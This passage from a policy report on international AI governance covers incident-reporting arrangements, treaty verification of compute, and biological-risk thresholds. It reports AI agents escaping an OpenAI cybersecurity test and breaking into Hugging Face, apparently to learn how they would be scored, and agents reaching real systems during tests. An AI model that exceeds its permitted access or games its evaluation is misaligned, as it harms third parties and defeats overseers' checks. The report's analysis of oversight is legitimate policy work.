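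The comparison with a hotline fails because a government knows when it has launched one of its own missiles, but a frontier model belongs to a company, which may know about an accident days before any official does. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but it isn't obvious which models count as a side's own. If a firm in Singapore ran a Chinese open-weight model on American-owned servers and the model attacked a Japanese bank, the governments of Singapore, China and the United States could each say the model wasn't theirs.

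The response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster is a better precedent. Within months, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to notify others of an accident that may spread harmful radiation across a border, including accidents at facilities run by companies under its jurisdiction. An AI agreement could similarly require a developer's home government to notify other states of serious incidents. That government would then need a domestic law requiring the developer to notify it first, and quickly.

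The receiver of an AI warning would also need more technical detail than a hotline message usually contains, such as which accounts the agents were using and how to block them. It would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model. The receiver could not check that claim without seeing the developer's logs.

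### The Hugging Face break-in under both arrangements

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR investigated the incident and found that about 700 agents took part, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

Both the Paris Call and the US-China channel came later. If they had already existed, the parties would have had the following duties:

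| Who would tell whom | Paris Call | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | OpenAI's general promise to share information covers this, without a deadline | No duty |
| OpenAI tells a government | OpenAI's general promise to report covers this, but any choice of government would do | No duty on companies |
| One government tells another | Signatories such as France would take part in early warning, once they knew | The United States would alert China if it considered the incident serious |
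| Governments respond together | Signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism would help | No published plan |

OpenAI, the attacker's developer, and Hugging Face, the victim, have both signed the Paris Call, so both would have promised to share information. But the US government, which is the most able to investigate OpenAI, has not signed. OpenAI could have reported the incident directly to the French government, which might have taken an interest because Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. A short email to an official in Norway would also have counted as reporting the incident.

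Under the US-China channel, American officials would have had to decide whether a break-in at Hugging Face, a company based in New York, concerned China. There is a good argument that it did, because Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, and an intruder who altered those files could reach users in many countries. But a useful warning would also have revealed something to Beijing about what OpenAI's agents could do, and an official could easily have concluded that a contained incident did not require a warning.

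The existing laws might have achieved more than either arrangement. OpenAI has signed the EU code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches, including cyberattacks, but it could have argued that the deadline does not apply to a model it had not yet released. Most of the categories in California's law would not have applied because nobody was injured. The remaining one requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether that had happened long after the law's 15-day reporting deadline.

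### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, through luck or a late intervention, did not. An aviation case shows how keeping one private can endanger others. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United warned only its own pilots.

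Frontier AI is at a similar stage. Serious accidents are still rare, and near misses make up most of the evidence. Agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems during tests. If any developer had found a harmless leak in a test environment earlier and told the others, they could have checked their own test environments.

There are two reasonable objections to reporting near misses. A detailed account can show an attacker what to try, and a scheme that collected every strange chatbot reply would make the important reports hard to find. Both problems are manageable if the scheme defines a near miss narrowly. For example, developers might report any case in which an agent reached a computer it had no permission to use, or in which a safeguard against weapons misuse failed in a released model, even if no one was hurt.

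### Why firms and states keep quiet, and what other fields do about it

Liability gives companies a reason not to report an incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The next company to have a similar incident will know that its own report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

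American aviation regulators faced the same problem and responded by offering limited protection to pilots who report their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, so it does not shield anyone who has caused a disaster. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, similarly provides that notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability, though the company can still be liable for the breach.

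Removing names would work less well for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a dozen or so companies train frontier models, so a description of the model would often identify the company. Limiting who can read a report is more practical. Cyber security teams colour-code their messages to show how widely recipients may share them, from red for named people only to clear for everyone. They also report in stages. NIS2 requires a brief early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, so the first message can go out before anyone has collected the sensitive details. When an incident affects other EU countries, the national authority informs them while protecting the company's confidential information. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) presents cyber policy as a blueprint for cooperation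 on AI more generally, and it does seem the closest model for reporting.

Rivalry between companies is harder to overcome. Airlines share safety information partly because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them, and banks warn each other about hackers because the same hackers threaten them all. AI companies have a similar reason to warn one another when a criminal misuses their models. But when a company loses control of its own model, it has to report an incident it caused, and its competitors may quote the report to customers.

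Governments have a similar worry. Since 2021 China has required makers of software and network products to report newly discovered flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has warned that the state could stockpile these flaws for attacks. An American official who knows this will hesitate to tell Beijing exactly how an AI agent got into a network. The first alert should therefore probably contain only what the other side needs to protect itself, with the explanation of the cause to follow later or not at all.

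Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, even if they are rivals. Each of them may send a representative to the investigation. A similar rule for AI would require the country that suffered the damage to notify the home countries of the developer, the cloud company and the firm that deployed the agent. This would also help when the victim is the first to notice the incident, a case that the US-China channel, as Bessent describes it, does not clearly cover.

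Even these rules depend on governments being honest. In January 2020, Iran denied for three days that its forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner. It admitted this only after video of the missile had spread online and other governments had cited intelligence that Iran was responsible. An AI incident may leave no comparable evidence outside the developer's logs.

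## Checking compliance and the case for an international institution

If a developer's logs are the only evidence of what its AI agents did, other governments must either trust the developer or find a way to check. The same is true of a promise to limit how companies train models. None of the declarations since Bletchley includes a government's promise to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could do there. Inspectors could count and monitor chips fairly well, but would find it much harder to establish what a model can do.

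### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips, compare the count with the manufacturer's sales records and install cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that states could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Checking is easier because so few companies make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the advanced processors.

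Inspectors can also do some of this remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections, including tours in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else.

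Checking a declared training run takes more work. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record the data and code used between them. Inspectors would repeat the training for some of these intervals on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the result matched the next saved copy. A made-up record should fail this test, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a cheat could design code and data to pass it. According to Ansari, nobody yet has a version that can handle a frontier training run at a tolerable cost.

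Auditors can already check a company's safety procedures by reading its test records and interviewing staff. Whistleblower programmes also need little new technology, though Baker and colleagues say their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. It is harder to prove that the company is using the same model the auditors tested. Some chips have a secure mode that could show this without revealing the model, but Ansari found that it suited checks on a single chip better than checks on a model spread across hundreds of chips.

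| What to check | Possible now, if the state or company gives access | Needs years of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Counting chips on site, cameras, sales records | Location signals that a hostile owner cannot fake |
| Use of a data centre | Resident inspectors, power meters, cloud billing records | Network taps and sensors that both sides trust |
| Declared training runs | Reported totals, interviews with staff | Repeating samples of the training; tamper-resistant counters on chips |
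| Safety procedures | Audits of documents, interviews, whistleblowers | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. Counters that total a chip's operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres.

Other methods work only while operators cooperate. Software that recognises training from a data centre's power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem using electrical measurements taken from an Nvidia H200 chip while training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually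 Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks, but the device is still only a schematic design.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a developer wants to carry one out anyway. Each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. In practice the chips achieve 40% of that, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. The developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It therefore needs:

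10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts. This site would therefore draw about 32 megawatts, as much as about 25,000 American homes. The chips alone would cost around $1 billion at 2025 prices.

Such a site is hard to miss because it needs large cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. One program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Electricity records also help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power at night as during the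 day. A 2023 study estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. That was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since, but inspectors could still work through a list of that order of magnitude.

Finding the building does not reveal what its chips are doing. At a site with 100,000 chips, the forbidden run would take up only about 8% of a year's chip time, so inspectors could account for 90% of the year's total and still not rule the run out. This is why resident inspectors, or reliable counters on the chips, would matter even at known sites.

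A government could also try to hide a site, for example underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They start from data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for some 30 forbidden runs at once if one owner held them all. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

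### How the same run becomes harder to find

The estimate of 32,000 chips depends on assumptions that a developer can change. Better training methods are the main concern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. A developer can also train for longer or spread the work over several sites.

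| Version of the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 90 days at one site | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| Same ability after one year of better methods | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| Same ability after two years of better methods | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| Original run, but over 360 days | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| Original run, split among 32 sites | 1,000 | 1 MW |

Satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, and only the first two versions stay above that level. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

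Splitting a training run across sites is hard because the chips normally have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods greatly reduce this exchange. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that in one such project the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. These models were far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. If it can, tracking individual chips will still work, but looking for large buildings will not.

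A limit on training also fails to capture abilities that developers add later, since further training on a narrow task usually takes less than 1% of the original computing. A developer could also train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit. A treaty that limited training operations would therefore also need to require tests of what models can do. Inspecting biological work is even harder because a laboratory gives off no comparable signal.

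### Proposals for an institution

The institution suggested in the Call for Control would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. For verification, it could send its own inspectors or only approve methods for governments to use on each other. It could convene states only after somebody announced that a model had crossed a threshold, and the developer will usually know first. In the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders did not say whether the developer would have to tell the institution, whose test would count, or how soon states would have to meet. Without rules on these points, states might meet only after the company had released the model.

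Canada's Mark Carney has proposed a technology stability body. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Board is not based on a treaty and cannot compel its members. It coordinates financial standards, and its members review one another's progress. A similar body for AI could start quickly, perhaps under Britain's G20 presidency, but it would do little to deter a government that wanted to hide a training run.

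Canada has not publicly settled the details. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Carney called for ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, but the Canadian account of his meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

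Some company leaders would prefer an institution led by the United States. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. It would be similar to FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would reach most of the leading developers, but China would have no reason to trust its findings.

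Researchers have gone furthest by drafting treaties. One draft, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, which other states could join later. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would otherwise make the limits useless within a few years. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting the offending project. The treaty is meant to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

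Other researchers propose different limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap training at 10^25 operations, while two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^27. Under the example's assumptions, a 90-day run at the strictest limit, 10^24, needs about 320 chips, and one at the loosest needs 320,000. Satellites could easily find the larger site but would almost certainly miss the smaller one. Checking compliance with the strictest treaty would therefore depend almost entirely on chip records and on inspectors whom states had agreed to admit. That treaty would also have banned models that already existed when it was published, including DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

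### The comparison with the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Politicians often cite nuclear controls as a model for AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, wants AI rules modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Stan's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). The comparison fits only some parts of AI oversight.

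| Point of comparison | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Good, while few factories make them |
| How they find what a state has hidden | Satellite images and traces of radioactive material | Power, heat and purchase records | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones |
| How much is dangerous | About 8 kg of plutonium, a nearly fixed amount | Computing needs that fall about threefold a year | Poor |
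| Whether the product can spread | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them | Poor |
| What states get in return | Peaceful nuclear technology | Possibly chips or access to models | Good, if the states with the technology offer it |
| Whom the inspectors mainly watch | States without nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Poor |
| What follows a breach | The agency's board can refer it to the Security Council | The same route, where both could use a veto | Weak in both cases |

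Whom to inspect may be the most important question. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections required of other members. An AI agency would have to start with the two most powerful countries. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, because it let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention also applies the same rules to large and small states, and lets a member request an inspection at short notice. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that enforces the convention, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson argue that AI governance should follow earlier efforts to govern global risks (Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*).

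In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield responds to the complaint that software is intangible. He concedes that a finished model is intangible, but points out that making one takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of energy. His response works well for training but poorly for what happens afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the main difficulty to the difference between checking physical material and checking what a system can do. An IAEA inspector can measure plutonium and know roughly what it could become, but counting chips does not reveal whether a model can design a virus.

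Critics also say the IAEA has failed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. But the agency gained wider powers after the Iraqi case, and only a few states have nuclear weapons today. Belfield is right that this is a respectable record, though it took decades to build and began after Hiroshima had shown the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that governments do not yet agree as much about AI. Many of the researchers whose work it reviews expect several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

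The analogy therefore gives more support to an agency for chips and data centres than to one for models. Such an agency could keep the inventory and inspect large sites, while the AI security institutes continued testing what models can do.

### The EU rules that already bind

The European Union has set its own rules for AI developers without an international institution. Under its AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching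 the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. No international declaration on AI provides comparable enforcement powers.

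However, the Act depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. Ansari notes that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check how much computing a developer used. A 90-day training run at the EU threshold needs about 3,200 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably. The Commission also has no power to send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. Its real leverage is its control over access to the European market. The Act largely does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research outside Europe, or systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

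Researchers also disagree about the threshold. Some want to raise it to 10^26 operations so that it covers fewer models, while others think it is obsolete because smaller models can now reason well. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act contains no automatic adjustment.

Other countries could copy the European approach without a treaty. The head of the Future of Life Institute called on every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). But national laws would not let the United States see what a Chinese government laboratory was training, or let China see what an American one was training, so that would need an international agreement.

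### Secrecy, sovereignty, speed and advantage

Companies and governments would worry that inspectors could learn their secrets, since data centres hold model weights, training methods and sometimes military work. Counting chips and reading power meters reveals little of this, so secrecy is a weak argument against an inventory, though a stronger one against checks on training itself. Baker and colleagues propose tools that would analyse the data inside a secure system and give inspectors only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. These tools still need development, and Ansari doubts that any system could offer both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

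The United States and China also object on grounds of sovereignty. At the Security Council meeting, Kratsios repeated the American objection to global governance, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", AsiaOne reports. Fu's worry would be reasonable if an agreement relied on chips that somebody could switch off from abroad, since the United States and its allies dominate the supply chain. Some engineers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but no one has worked out such a design in detail. It would be simpler to leave out the off switch, since the IAEA's reports are useful even though it cannot close a reactor remotely.

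Speed is a more serious problem. If the most reliable chip-based methods take six to eight years, they may arrive after the models they were supposed to control. By then more countries may also be able to make advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that production could become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036. The best response is to begin with methods that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding limits as political support grows. A registry of new chips would be particularly urgent, because every chip sold without a record adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

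The hardest objection is that a rival might cheat and gain an advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Verification can deter cheating if it keeps hidden sites too small to be worth the risk, even if it misses some chips. In the example, a cheater with 3,200 secret chips would need about two and a half years to finish the training run that 32,000 chips complete in 90 days. Better methods would shorten that time, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and an agreement that depended on them would need regular revision.

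Both countries could also gain from being checked. Washington restricts chip exports to China partly because it cannot see how buyers use the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could replace some of these blanket bans. American firms could then sell more chips, and China could buy them if inspectors had access. The IAEA is based on a similar bargain, in which states accept inspection in exchange for technology. But Washington would have to trust the checks enough to give up controls it already has.

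## How biological risk already enters AI agreements

Only people who know biology can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and governments are unlikely to compare results unless their agreements name the danger. Most of the texts since Bletchley mention biology, usually in a single phrase. AI companies have defined the danger in more detail and hold much of the recent evidence.

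### What governments wrote about biology

At Bletchley, governments said they were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI in cyber security and biotechnology. In the Hiroshima code, issued the same week, G7 leaders listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that developers should look for. Ministers in Seoul were more specific, describing it as a severe risk if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. This wording does not cover help to a state's own weapons programme.

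| Text | Wording on biology | What signers would test | What they would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Biotechnology is a field of special concern | Dangerous capabilities in general | No promise on biological incidents |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons is a severe risk | Whatever the planned shared thresholds turn out to cover | No promise on biological incidents |
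| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Models before release, for dangers the leaders did not list | Serious safety incidents, which the leaders did not define |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | CBRN misuse is a focus of evaluation | Help with CBRN weapons, alongside cyber misuse and loss of control | Cyber and AI control incidents, and other "precursor signals of serious harm" |

The Paris signatories went furthest on testing. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, they promise a common evaluation framework with a particular focus on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains". Ignoring biology would break that promise. But the signatories did not say which potential users the tests should consider. Advice that would be new to a student may be useless to an experienced virologist, so two institutes could both test for CBRN misuse and answer different questions.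 Much of what they learned would also be too sensitive to publish.

Biology is missing from the Paris clause on incidents. If a developer discovered that a customer had spent weeks using its model to plan experiments on a dangerous virus, this would be neither a cyber incident, since nobody had broken into a computer, nor a loss of control, since the model had done what its user wanted. The developer could report it as a precursor signal, but the clause requires such signals to be "material", and the developer would have to judge that for itself. The signatories also want alert systems to build on existing arrangements, including those for cyber security, so a biological warning might go first to people who defend networks.

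The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, does not mention biology, probably because the leaders who issued it were responding to break-ins by AI agents. An advantage of its general wording is that "serious safety incidents" could include a biological incident without an amendment. But a government that preferred to keep quiet about such an incident could argue that the phrase does not cover it.

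### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It explains them in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI also set two levels, High and Critical, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
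|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | The model could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | The model gives such a person meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new one without human involvement |

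The two lower thresholds are similar. OpenAI's fixed baseline is useful because without one a company could argue that its model adds little to what rival chatbots already offer. The higher thresholds differ more. A model that helped a competent expert create something new and highly dangerous would reach OpenAI's threshold, even if it could not replace the best specialists. A model that made a known agent by running laboratory equipment on its own would also reach OpenAI's threshold, but might not reach Anthropic's, which concerns novel weapons. If governments want shared thresholds, they will have to choose between definitions like these or write their own.

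In 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help to people with basic training. A year later it was unsure whether its models could give such help to experts. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and in September 2026 it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower one. It judged that Mythos 5 was still below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

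In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

These findings depend on wording that Anthropic can change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that Anthropic revised the higher threshold in version 3.3 of its safety policy. The threshold previously concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but a model now meets it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among its policy changes.

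The new wording looks more demanding. A model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them, which is roughly how Anthropic describes Mythos 5 without its safeguards. The company may have good reasons for the change, since "assisting" a team is vague and almost any good search tool would qualify. But a developer that writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results has a lot of room to avoid an inconvenient answer, even if it acts in good faith.

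Outsiders would also find the judgement hard to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that it rested mostly on sessions in which people, some of them experts, worked with the model and looked for weaknesses in its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Expert sessions are probably a better guide than automated tests because they are closer to how a real team would use a model. But they are slow and expensive, their results depend on which experts take part, and a foreign institute could not simply rerun them from a public repository.

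Safeguards can vary widely in strictness even when the threshold that triggers them stays the same. Anthropic's main safeguard is a classifier, a program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut blocked biology requests on that model by about 85%, because too many of them had been harmless. Anthropic still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been right, since blocking requests can also delay cancer research.

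Some scientists can get access without these blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A private company therefore decides which laboratories may use one of the strongest research tools available. Most of the 2026 signatories say they want both safety and wider access, but they have not yet agreed on common criteria for that decision.

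### What a trial with 153 novices found

Tests of a model's knowledge do not show whether a person can use that knowledge in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

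The AI users could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers consulted their funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, but gave them no authority over the design.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
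| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, AI made no significant difference, but so few people finished that the trial could not reliably have detected a moderate effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (5.2% ÷ 6.6%), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

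Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. AI users did better in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. They also got further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was most likely small, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

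Most of the novices with access to AI models failed, even though one of those models, OpenAI's o3, had beaten most specialists in the virology test. The models made mistakes, and the novices may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. AI users first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

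The conditions were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials. But they worked alone, could not study between sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI. A group with patience and some scientific education might have got more help from the same models.

The trial is a weak guide to the models of late 2026 because its estimate of 1.4 applies to those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and they expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. The trial's most lasting finding is that test scores overstated how much AI helped beginners with practical work. Some of that gap should remain, because a better chatbot still cannot give beginners steady hands. According to Anthropic's *Detecting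 and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company can no longer give that assurance. Repeating the trial with current models, and adding a group of trained biologists, would give governments more information than another set of exam questions.

Many specialists already expect a larger effect. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was AI helping less-skilled people and states. This is an informed opinion, but forecasters overestimated how well novices in the trial would do, expecting 27% of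 the AI users to finish the core tasks.

### The cases that Anthropic and Google disclosed

A trial cannot show who asks for such help outside the laboratory, but AI companies can see this better than most governments. Two of them published biological cases in September 2026. Google's appeared on 8 September in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It concerned a single user who tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

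Two days later Anthropic described five cases, in which the users were working scientists and their purpose was much less clear:

- A company that resold access to AI models served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. One request, which Anthropic's classifier blocked, was for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, at a military research institute.
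- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they had given mainly clerical help.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the research aimed to weaken a virus.
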